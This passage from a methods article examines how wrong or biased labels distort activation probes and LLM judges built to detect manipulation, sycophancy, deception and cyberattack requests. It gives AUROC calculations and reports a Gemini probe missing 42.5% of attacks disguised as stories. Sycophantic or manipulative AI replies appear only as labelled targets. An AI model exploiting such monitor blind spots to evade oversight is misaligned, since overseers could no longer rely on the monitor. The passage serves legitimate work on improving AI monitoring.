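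The sycophancy data also shows how a probe can score well by detecting something simpler than the labelled behaviour. A reply counted as sycophantic if it agreed with a user's false claim. To stop probes from learning mere agreement, the dataset included candid replies that agreed with true claims, which made up 29% of the negatives in training. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check whether the probes could tell the two kinds of agreement apart. If the test set had the same share, a probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of negatives that disagreed and tie it with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The best probe's 0.879 is barely higher. A manipulation dataset would have the same problem if only a few of its negatives contained honest deadlines, because a probe could still score well just by detecting deadlines.

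### Using several raters' answers

When several people have labelled each reply, a researcher can train on the share who said yes instead of the majority verdict. For logistic regression, this is the same as including a copy of the reply for each rater, with that rater's label. Training on the share preserves the difference between a unanimous verdict and a narrow one, and reduces the effect of any one careless answer. However, it assumes that the average rater is right. In the tone example, plain manipulation would get an average label of 0.6 and warm harmless replies 0.4, so the probe would still learn to respond to tone.

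Majority voting can do better if each rater misses a different 40% of the plain manipulation. For every kind of reply, most raters in a large panel would then give the correct label. The error rate falls slowly as raters are added, though. The majority vote of five raters would still be wrong on 32% of the two difficult groups, which gives w = (1.37, 0.63).

A more elaborate approach estimates how reliable each rater is. Dawid and Skene proposed the classic version in 1979. It starts from something like the majority verdict and counts how often each rater misses a positive or wrongly flags a negative. It then recalculates the probability that each reply is positive, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose a rater who errs on 10% of replies labels a reply manipulative, while two raters who each err on 40% label it harmless. If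 manipulative and harmless replies are equally common, the odds that this reply is manipulative are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, even though the majority labelled it harmless.

This calculation multiplies the raters' evidence together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once we know the true label. Raters who share a habit violate this assumption because they make the same mistakes, and the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which combines several imperfect labellers, uses a weaker assumption that allows them to share a source of error as long as the researcher has recorded it and included it in the model. For manipulation, this would mean recording each reply's tone and estimating every rater's error rates separately for warm and plain replies. If all the raters mislabel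 some warm replies as manipulative for a reason nobody has recorded, the method will still count those replies as manipulative.

When raters have different ideas of what counts as manipulation, a single set of labels may be the wrong goal. A researcher can instead train a separate output for each group of raters, such as strict and lenient ones. In a large neural network, these outputs would share most of the network, so training on one group's labels could improve the outputs for the others. A linear probe reads fixed activations and has no shared layers to train, so separate outputs are just separate probes with fewer labels each. Raters within each group also have to label consistently, and someone has to decide which raters belong to which group.

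Training a separate probe on the labels from each group of raters can reveal a bias that only one group has. If half the raters judge by tone and the other half make no mistakes, their probes would be (1.2, 0.8) and (2, 0), while pooling all the labels would give (1.6, 0.4). The difference between the two groups' probes shows that they treat tone differently, but not which group is right, since warmth could be part of what makes some replies manipulative.

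### Holding tone and user fixed

If a researcher has recorded each reply's tone, they can repair the difference of means without changing any labels, by computing it separately for warm and plain replies and averaging the two results. Of the 140 warm replies that the raters labelled manipulative, 100 really are, so their first entry averages (100 − 40) / 140, or 0.43. The first entry of the 60 warm replies labelled harmless averages −1. The difference is 1.43, and it is the same among plain replies. The difference in the second entry is zero because each comparison is between replies of the same tone. Averaging the two results therefore gives w = (1.43, 0).

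This works because the errors are random within each tone. If raters judge a reply more harshly when the user seems vulnerable, comparing replies to similar users would remove that effect in the same way. The method fails if the errors depend on something nobody recorded, or if the model represents manipulation differently in warm and plain replies. Recording every relevant feature is difficult, but *Probing the Probes* (2025) suggests a way to look for missing ones. It trained a second probe only on negative examples that the first had wrongly flagged, to see how much the first relied on features that merely accompany the concept. With manipulation, someone would have to check the flagged replies carefully, because the original labels would hide many of the probe's mistakes.

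A stricter version is to write matched pairs of replies to the same user in the same tone, with a false deadline in only one of them. Subtracting one reply's activation from the other's cancels whatever the two have in common. The writer already knows which reply has the tactic, so no rater has to find it. The replies have to differ only in the tactic, though. If the harmless reply mentions no deadline at all, the probe may learn to detect any deadline, including honest ones.

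*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that probes trained on narrow pairs can fail. Two earlier probes trained on minimal pairs, including the yes-or-no questions that worked well on sleeper agents, failed on a test with characters who hold false beliefs. Most of the other earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on that test. The paper's own probe, whose training data included cases where the truth conflicted with the instructions, reached 0.98. It also ranked every pair correctly on the three datasets designed to expose probes that track something other than truth. For manipulation, such conflicting cases would include warm harmless replies, plainly worded manipulation and honest deadlines.

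Varying the tone can also help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* added examples in four styles, including pirate speech and formal prose, to the training set for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model. Average AUROC on four other styles rose from 0.921 to 0.983. Another probe trained without the extra styles scored only 0.485, but it read a different layer, so much of the difference between 0.485 and 0.983 came from changing the layer. The labels still came from the instruction to lie, and the paper acknowledges that the improved probe may just be better at recognizing that instruction in any style.

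## How wrong labels distort a probe's test score

Wrong labels in a test set can make a probe look worse or better than it is. Random errors pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Systematic errors can raise the score if the probe makes the same mistakes as whoever labelled the test set.

### Random errors

Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really harmless, b the share of labelled negatives that are really manipulative, and A the probe's true AUROC. If the errors are random, each pairing of a labelled positive with a labelled negative falls into one of four groups.

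| Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Harmless | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Harmless | Harmless | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Manipulative | Manipulative | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Harmless | Manipulative | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2

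*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this formula. Suppose one rater labels a balanced test set and gets 17% of the replies wrong, which may have been the *Survivor* raters' error rate. A perfect probe would score 0.66 + 0.17 = 0.83, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.76. If the labels came from a majority vote of five such raters, about 4% would be wrong and a perfect probe would score 0.96.

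The measured score still rises with the true one, so the better of two probes will tend to score higher. Menon and colleagues conclude that researchers can use noisy labels to maximise AUROC without knowing the error rates. But wrong labels shrink the gap between probes, so researchers need a larger test set to tell them apart. With the single rater, true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 would become 0.80 and 0.73.

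If 17% of the test labels are thought to be wrong at random, a perfect probe should score about 0.83, because it disagrees with the wrong labels. A clearly higher score, such as 0.90, means that either the labels contain fewer errors than the researcher thought or the probe has learned to predict some of the errors.

### When manipulation is rare

Label errors distort a probe's test score much more when few replies are manipulative. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are manipulative, and raters catch 90% of these but wrongly flag 2% of the rest. The raters then flag 288 replies, of which only 90 are manipulative. Scored against these labels, a probe that identified every reply correctly would appear to catch only 31% of the manipulative ones.

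| | Labelled manipulative | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 |

The raters label about 98% of the replies correctly, but 198 of the 288 labelled positives are wrong (a = 0.69). Only 0.1% of the labelled negatives are wrong (b = 0.001), so a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of about 0.66. Balancing the test set by keeping only 288 of the labelled negatives wouldn't change this score, because a and b would stay the same.

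Catching all 100 manipulative replies would raise the limit only to 0.67, while halving the wrong flags would raise it to 0.74. The cheapest fix is to have careful raters recheck the 288 labelled positives. If they removed every wrong flag, a perfect probe would score above 0.99, even without anyone rechecking the other 9,712 replies.

The errors also distort the rates measured at a fixed cut-off. A probe that catches 80% of manipulative replies and flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 72 of the 90 replies correctly labelled manipulative and about 2 of the 198 wrongly labelled manipulative, so it would seem to catch only 26%. Menon and colleagues give equations for recovering the true rates from the measured ones when a and b are known. The equations divide by 1 − a − b, which is 0.31 here, so they roughly triple any uncertainty in the measurements.

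### Systematic errors

None of these corrections work if the errors depend on something the probe can detect. In the earlier example, raters associate manipulation with a warm tone. Of the replies they label manipulative, 70% are warm, compared with 30% of those they label harmless. If we pair a random reply labelled manipulative with a random one labelled harmless, a detector of tone alone ranks the pair correctly 49% of the time and ties 42% of the time. Ties count as half, so its measured AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, although it can't detect manipulation.

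| Detector | AUROC on the raters' labels | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of manipulation | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Detector of tone alone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on the raters' labels | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The last row shows the earlier difference-of-means probe for a model that represents tone twice as strongly as manipulation. It scores higher than the perfect detector because it reproduces some of the raters' mistakes. A researcher who chose between the two by test score would pick the worse one, and a larger test set would make them more confident in that choice.

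### One judge for training and testing

The same thing can happen when one LLM judge labels both the training set and the test set. The test then measures how well the probe predicts that judge.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in their own study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Like manipulation, "high-stakes" is a matter of degree. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, varying their language, length and tone, and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. For testing, the researchers had GPT-4o use the same prompt to rate six existing datasets, including doctor-patient conversations and social media posts about mental health.

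The best probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and averaged about 0.92 on the six outside datasets. The second result shows that the probes work on very different kinds of text. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's high-stakes labels are correct, because GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets as well as the synthetic examples.

The researchers give two reasons to trust the labels. First, they rated 20 samples from each dataset themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 87%, more often than they agreed with each other (78%). This comparison favours GPT-4o because the datasets contained only examples that it had found clear. Second, the stakes ratings correlate with some kinds of deceptive behaviour. This is weak support, since the correlation was clear in two deception datasets, absent in two and negative in a fifth.

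Adding as few as 32 examples from the same sources as the test datasets to the training data improved the probes significantly. But GPT-4o had labelled those examples too, so part of the gain may have come from the probes learning how GPT-4o rates that kind of text.

Using a different LLM judge to label the test set helps less than one might expect, because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two replies, where the correct choice was already known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges together provide about as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent ones. On a safety dataset, their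 average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

Errors by these and other leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models, so a small model would be a more independent check, though a less accurate one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that LLMs and another kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters or conventions nobody had told the judges about.

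A probe's test score may also depend on which model is probed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own family, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. A probe that reads the activations of a model related to the judge could likewise score too high, because it could make the same errors as the judge.

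### Leaving out unclear cases

McKenzie and colleagues discarded every example that GPT-4o gave a stakes rating from 4 to 7 or on which it reported low confidence. They filtered the test data as well as the training data, so the test left out the examples that are hardest to classify.

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of clearly manipulative, borderline manipulative, borderline harmless and clearly harmless replies. A probe correctly ranks 100% of pairs of one manipulative and one harmless reply when both are clear, 90% when one is borderline and 60% when both are. Its AUROC on the whole set is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.85. Dropping the borderline replies raises the AUROC to 1.0 without changing the probe.

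A monitor in real use has to score borderline replies too, and it may make far more mistakes on them, as Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative cues did. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) studied whether language models hold their position or give in when challenged. Two people labelled the same 30 replies, and their agreement was only 0.395 (kappa). Most disagreements between people and the LLM judge were about replies that partly gave in, the kind of reply that a filter for clarity would remove.

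Filters can also remove difficult cases even when nobody has rated their difficulty. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested whether probes could detect wrong answers from GPT-4o. They sampled five answers to each factual question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This excludes questions the model gets right only some of the time, where a warning might be particularly useful.

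Filtering out examples with no agreed label is reasonable, since a probe's score on them is hard to interpret. But researchers can keep them as a separate test set and report how many there were. The number matters because a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the clearest 90% of replies is much more useful than one with the same score on the clearest 30%.

### Cut-offs and false alarms in a probe for Gemini

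A company that runs a probe on all its traffic also has to choose a cut-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose one for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes Google has since deployed.

The team chose the cut-off that gave the lowest weighted average of error rates on a validation set. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. The team then tested the probes on kinds of prompts it had not used to set the cut-off. These are some results for the probe it selected.

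| Test prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% flagged |
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% flagged |
| Harmless longer conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% flagged |
| Short requests for help with an attack | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% missed |
| Attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories | 42.5% missed |

The overall weighted error was 2.64%, which gives little idea of how much the rates vary. The results also depend on the weights. In an earlier version, where missed attacks had a weight of 1, the same type of probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed 16.7% of the short attacks and 69.6% of the disguised ones. The team raised the weight because it considered so many misses unacceptable.

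When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a million prompts were attacks, all of them short requests, the probe would catch about 914 of them. It would also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only 12% of its flags would be right. Kramár and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

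Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless short cybersecurity questions in the test set. Disguising an attack as a story could have made it harmless, so the team had a model check that the resulting replies were still harmful. Even with these precautions, the team suspects that wrong labels account for some of the errors. A test set of manipulative replies written by a language model needs a similar check that the replies are actually manipulative.

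Ordinary traffic is a riskier source of negatives for a manipulation probe, because nobody knows how much manipulation it contains. If 1% of the replies labelled as negatives are manipulative and a probe catches 90% of them, its measured false alarm rate will be at least 0.9%, even if it never flags a harmless reply. People therefore need to read a sample of the flagged replies before counting them as false alarms.

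### Margins of error

The percentages for harmless longer conversations in the Gemini study are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 such conversations. If so, the selected probe flagged seven of them, and its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

Kramár and colleagues calculated error margins for the overall scores in two ways, neither of which accounts for wrong labels. For probes, the margins show how much the result would vary if the team trained another 100 versions and chose the one that scored best on the validation set. For language models, they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts.

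A researcher can use the AUROC formula to account for uncertainty about the label error rate. Suppose a probe scores 0.85, and a recheck suggests that between 5% and 15% of the labels in each class are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the true AUROC is (0.85 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 0.89. If 15% are wrong, it is (0.85 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 1.0. The probe could therefore be anywhere from fairly good to perfect. This range assumes that the errors are random. If the probe shares the raters' biases, the true AUROC could be below 0.85.

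### Scores by level of agreement

When several people have labelled each reply, a researcher can report one test score for the replies they all labelled the same way and another for those they disagreed on. This requires no further labelling if each person's labels are still available.

A low score on the replies that split the raters two to one could be due to a poor probe or to wrong majority labels. If three raters each mislabelled 11% of a balanced set, independently of one another, about 11% of the majority labels on these split replies would be wrong, and a perfect probe would score 0.89 on them. Careless mistakes at that rate could not alone explain a much lower score.

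Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, compare a classifier's predictions with each rater's opinion instead of the majority label. They first estimate how often raters contradict themselves when asked the same question twice, to separate lasting opinions from slips. On a dataset of toxic online comments, models had reached AUROCs of up to 0.95 on the majority labels. Gordon and colleagues calculate that even a classifier that predicted every majority label correctly would reach only 0.73 against the raters' own lasting opinions.

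We can do a rougher version of this calculation with the labels that students gave the film dialogues. A detector that gave the majority verdict on each dialogue would agree with 96% of the students' individual "yes" answers and 80% of their "no" answers. Its AUROC against the individual answers would be (0.96 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.88. Removing careless answers would raise this figure, but the students didn't label dialogues twice, so we can't tell by how much.

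This kind of score is useful when raters disagree about what counts as manipulation, because it shows how many people would object to the probe's decisions. It is less suitable for questions of fact, because a probe shouldn't lose points for finding a false deadline that one rater overlooked.

### A separate panel

A panel that had no part in labelling the training data can reveal whether a probe has learned the original raters' habits, even if the panel is no more accurate than those raters. Suppose its members make random errors on 20% of replies, the same overall error rate as the raters who went by tone. On the panel's labels, the perfect detector would score 0.80, the trained probe 0.65 and the detector of tone alone 0.50. The errors make the scores too low but leave the detectors in the right order.

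The panel needs to work without seeing the judge's labels, which could influence its answers. It should also include people whose backgrounds differ from those of the original raters, because they are less likely to share the raters' habits.

Finding enough positives takes the most work. Tillman and Mossing tested their harassment probes on 149 positive and 373 negative passages that experts had labelled by hand. With a test set of this size, an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about ±0.03, and halving the margin would take four times as many passages. If only 1% of chatbot replies are manipulative, a panel would have to read about 15,000 random replies to find 149 positives. The panel could read far fewer if it labelled only replies that a probe or judge had flagged, but the test set would then leave out manipulation that both had missed.

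### Correcting a judge with expert labels

Researchers can also have an LLM judge label a large test set and use a small number of expert labels to correct the result. The technique is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's label − expert's label)

The researcher calculates the last term on replies that both the judge and the experts have labelled.

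Suppose a probe flags 5,000 replies and the judge labels 80% of them manipulative. On another 200 flagged replies, the judge labels 160 manipulative and the experts label 140. The difference is 20 out of 200, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting that from 80% gives an estimate that about 70% of the probe's flags are right.

How much the judge's labels help depends on its error rate as well as its average bias. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 28 of the 200 replies, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 5.1 points, compared with 6.4 points using the expert labels alone. The 5,000 judged replies add about as much precision as 108 more expert labels would. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 44 replies, the corrected figure is slightly less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

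*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the correction can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few expert labels, and sets a minimum of 15. Rare manipulation requires many more, because if 1% of replies were manipulative, a random sample of 15 would have an 86% chance of containing none.

The basic formula corrects averages, but AUROC is calculated from pairs of replies. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method for a similar reason, since people had labelled single documents while the score applied to whole search queries. A simpler option for a probe is to estimate the share of manipulative replies separately among the replies the probe flagged and among those it didn't.

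Measuring how much manipulation a probe misses takes the most expert labelling. Suppose the probe has flagged 5,000 of 100,000 replies, 3,500 of them correctly, and experts find two manipulative replies in a random sample of 200 that it didn't flag. The best estimate is that the probe missed 950 manipulative replies and caught 79% of the total. But the true rate among unflagged replies could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the probe may have caught as few as 51% or as many as 97%. Experts can narrow this range with fewer labels by checking a larger share of the replies that scored just below the cut-off, as long as the researcher adjusts for the uneven sampling.

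### Comparison with a text-only classifier

A classifier that sees only the words of a reply can show whether a probe's score depends on information beyond the text. The simplest such classifier counts words. McKenzie and colleagues trained one on their synthetic data, and it did much worse than their probe on the outside datasets, so the probe was doing more than counting words. Single words could still mislead the probe, however. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped doing so when the researchers removed "emergency".

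A language model prompted with the definition is a stronger comparison. Prompting the same Llama model gave a higher average AUROC than the probe, but took far more compute. Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model directly worked reasonably well, and that probes could do substantially better with enough training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of such comparisons as mixed. For example, probes did at least as well as text-based monitors at detecting dishonest answers to unsafe requests, but access to a model's internal activity did not help an AI agent audit other models.

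If an LLM judge assigned the labels by reading the text, another copy of the judge can reproduce them from the text alone. Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier then can't show that the probe detects anything a reader would miss. To test whether it does, researchers need labels based on evidence outside the text, such as a log showing that the booking tool had failed, and they need to give the text-only classifier exactly what the user could see. Even without such a test, a probe may be worth using because it needs less compute than an LLM judge.
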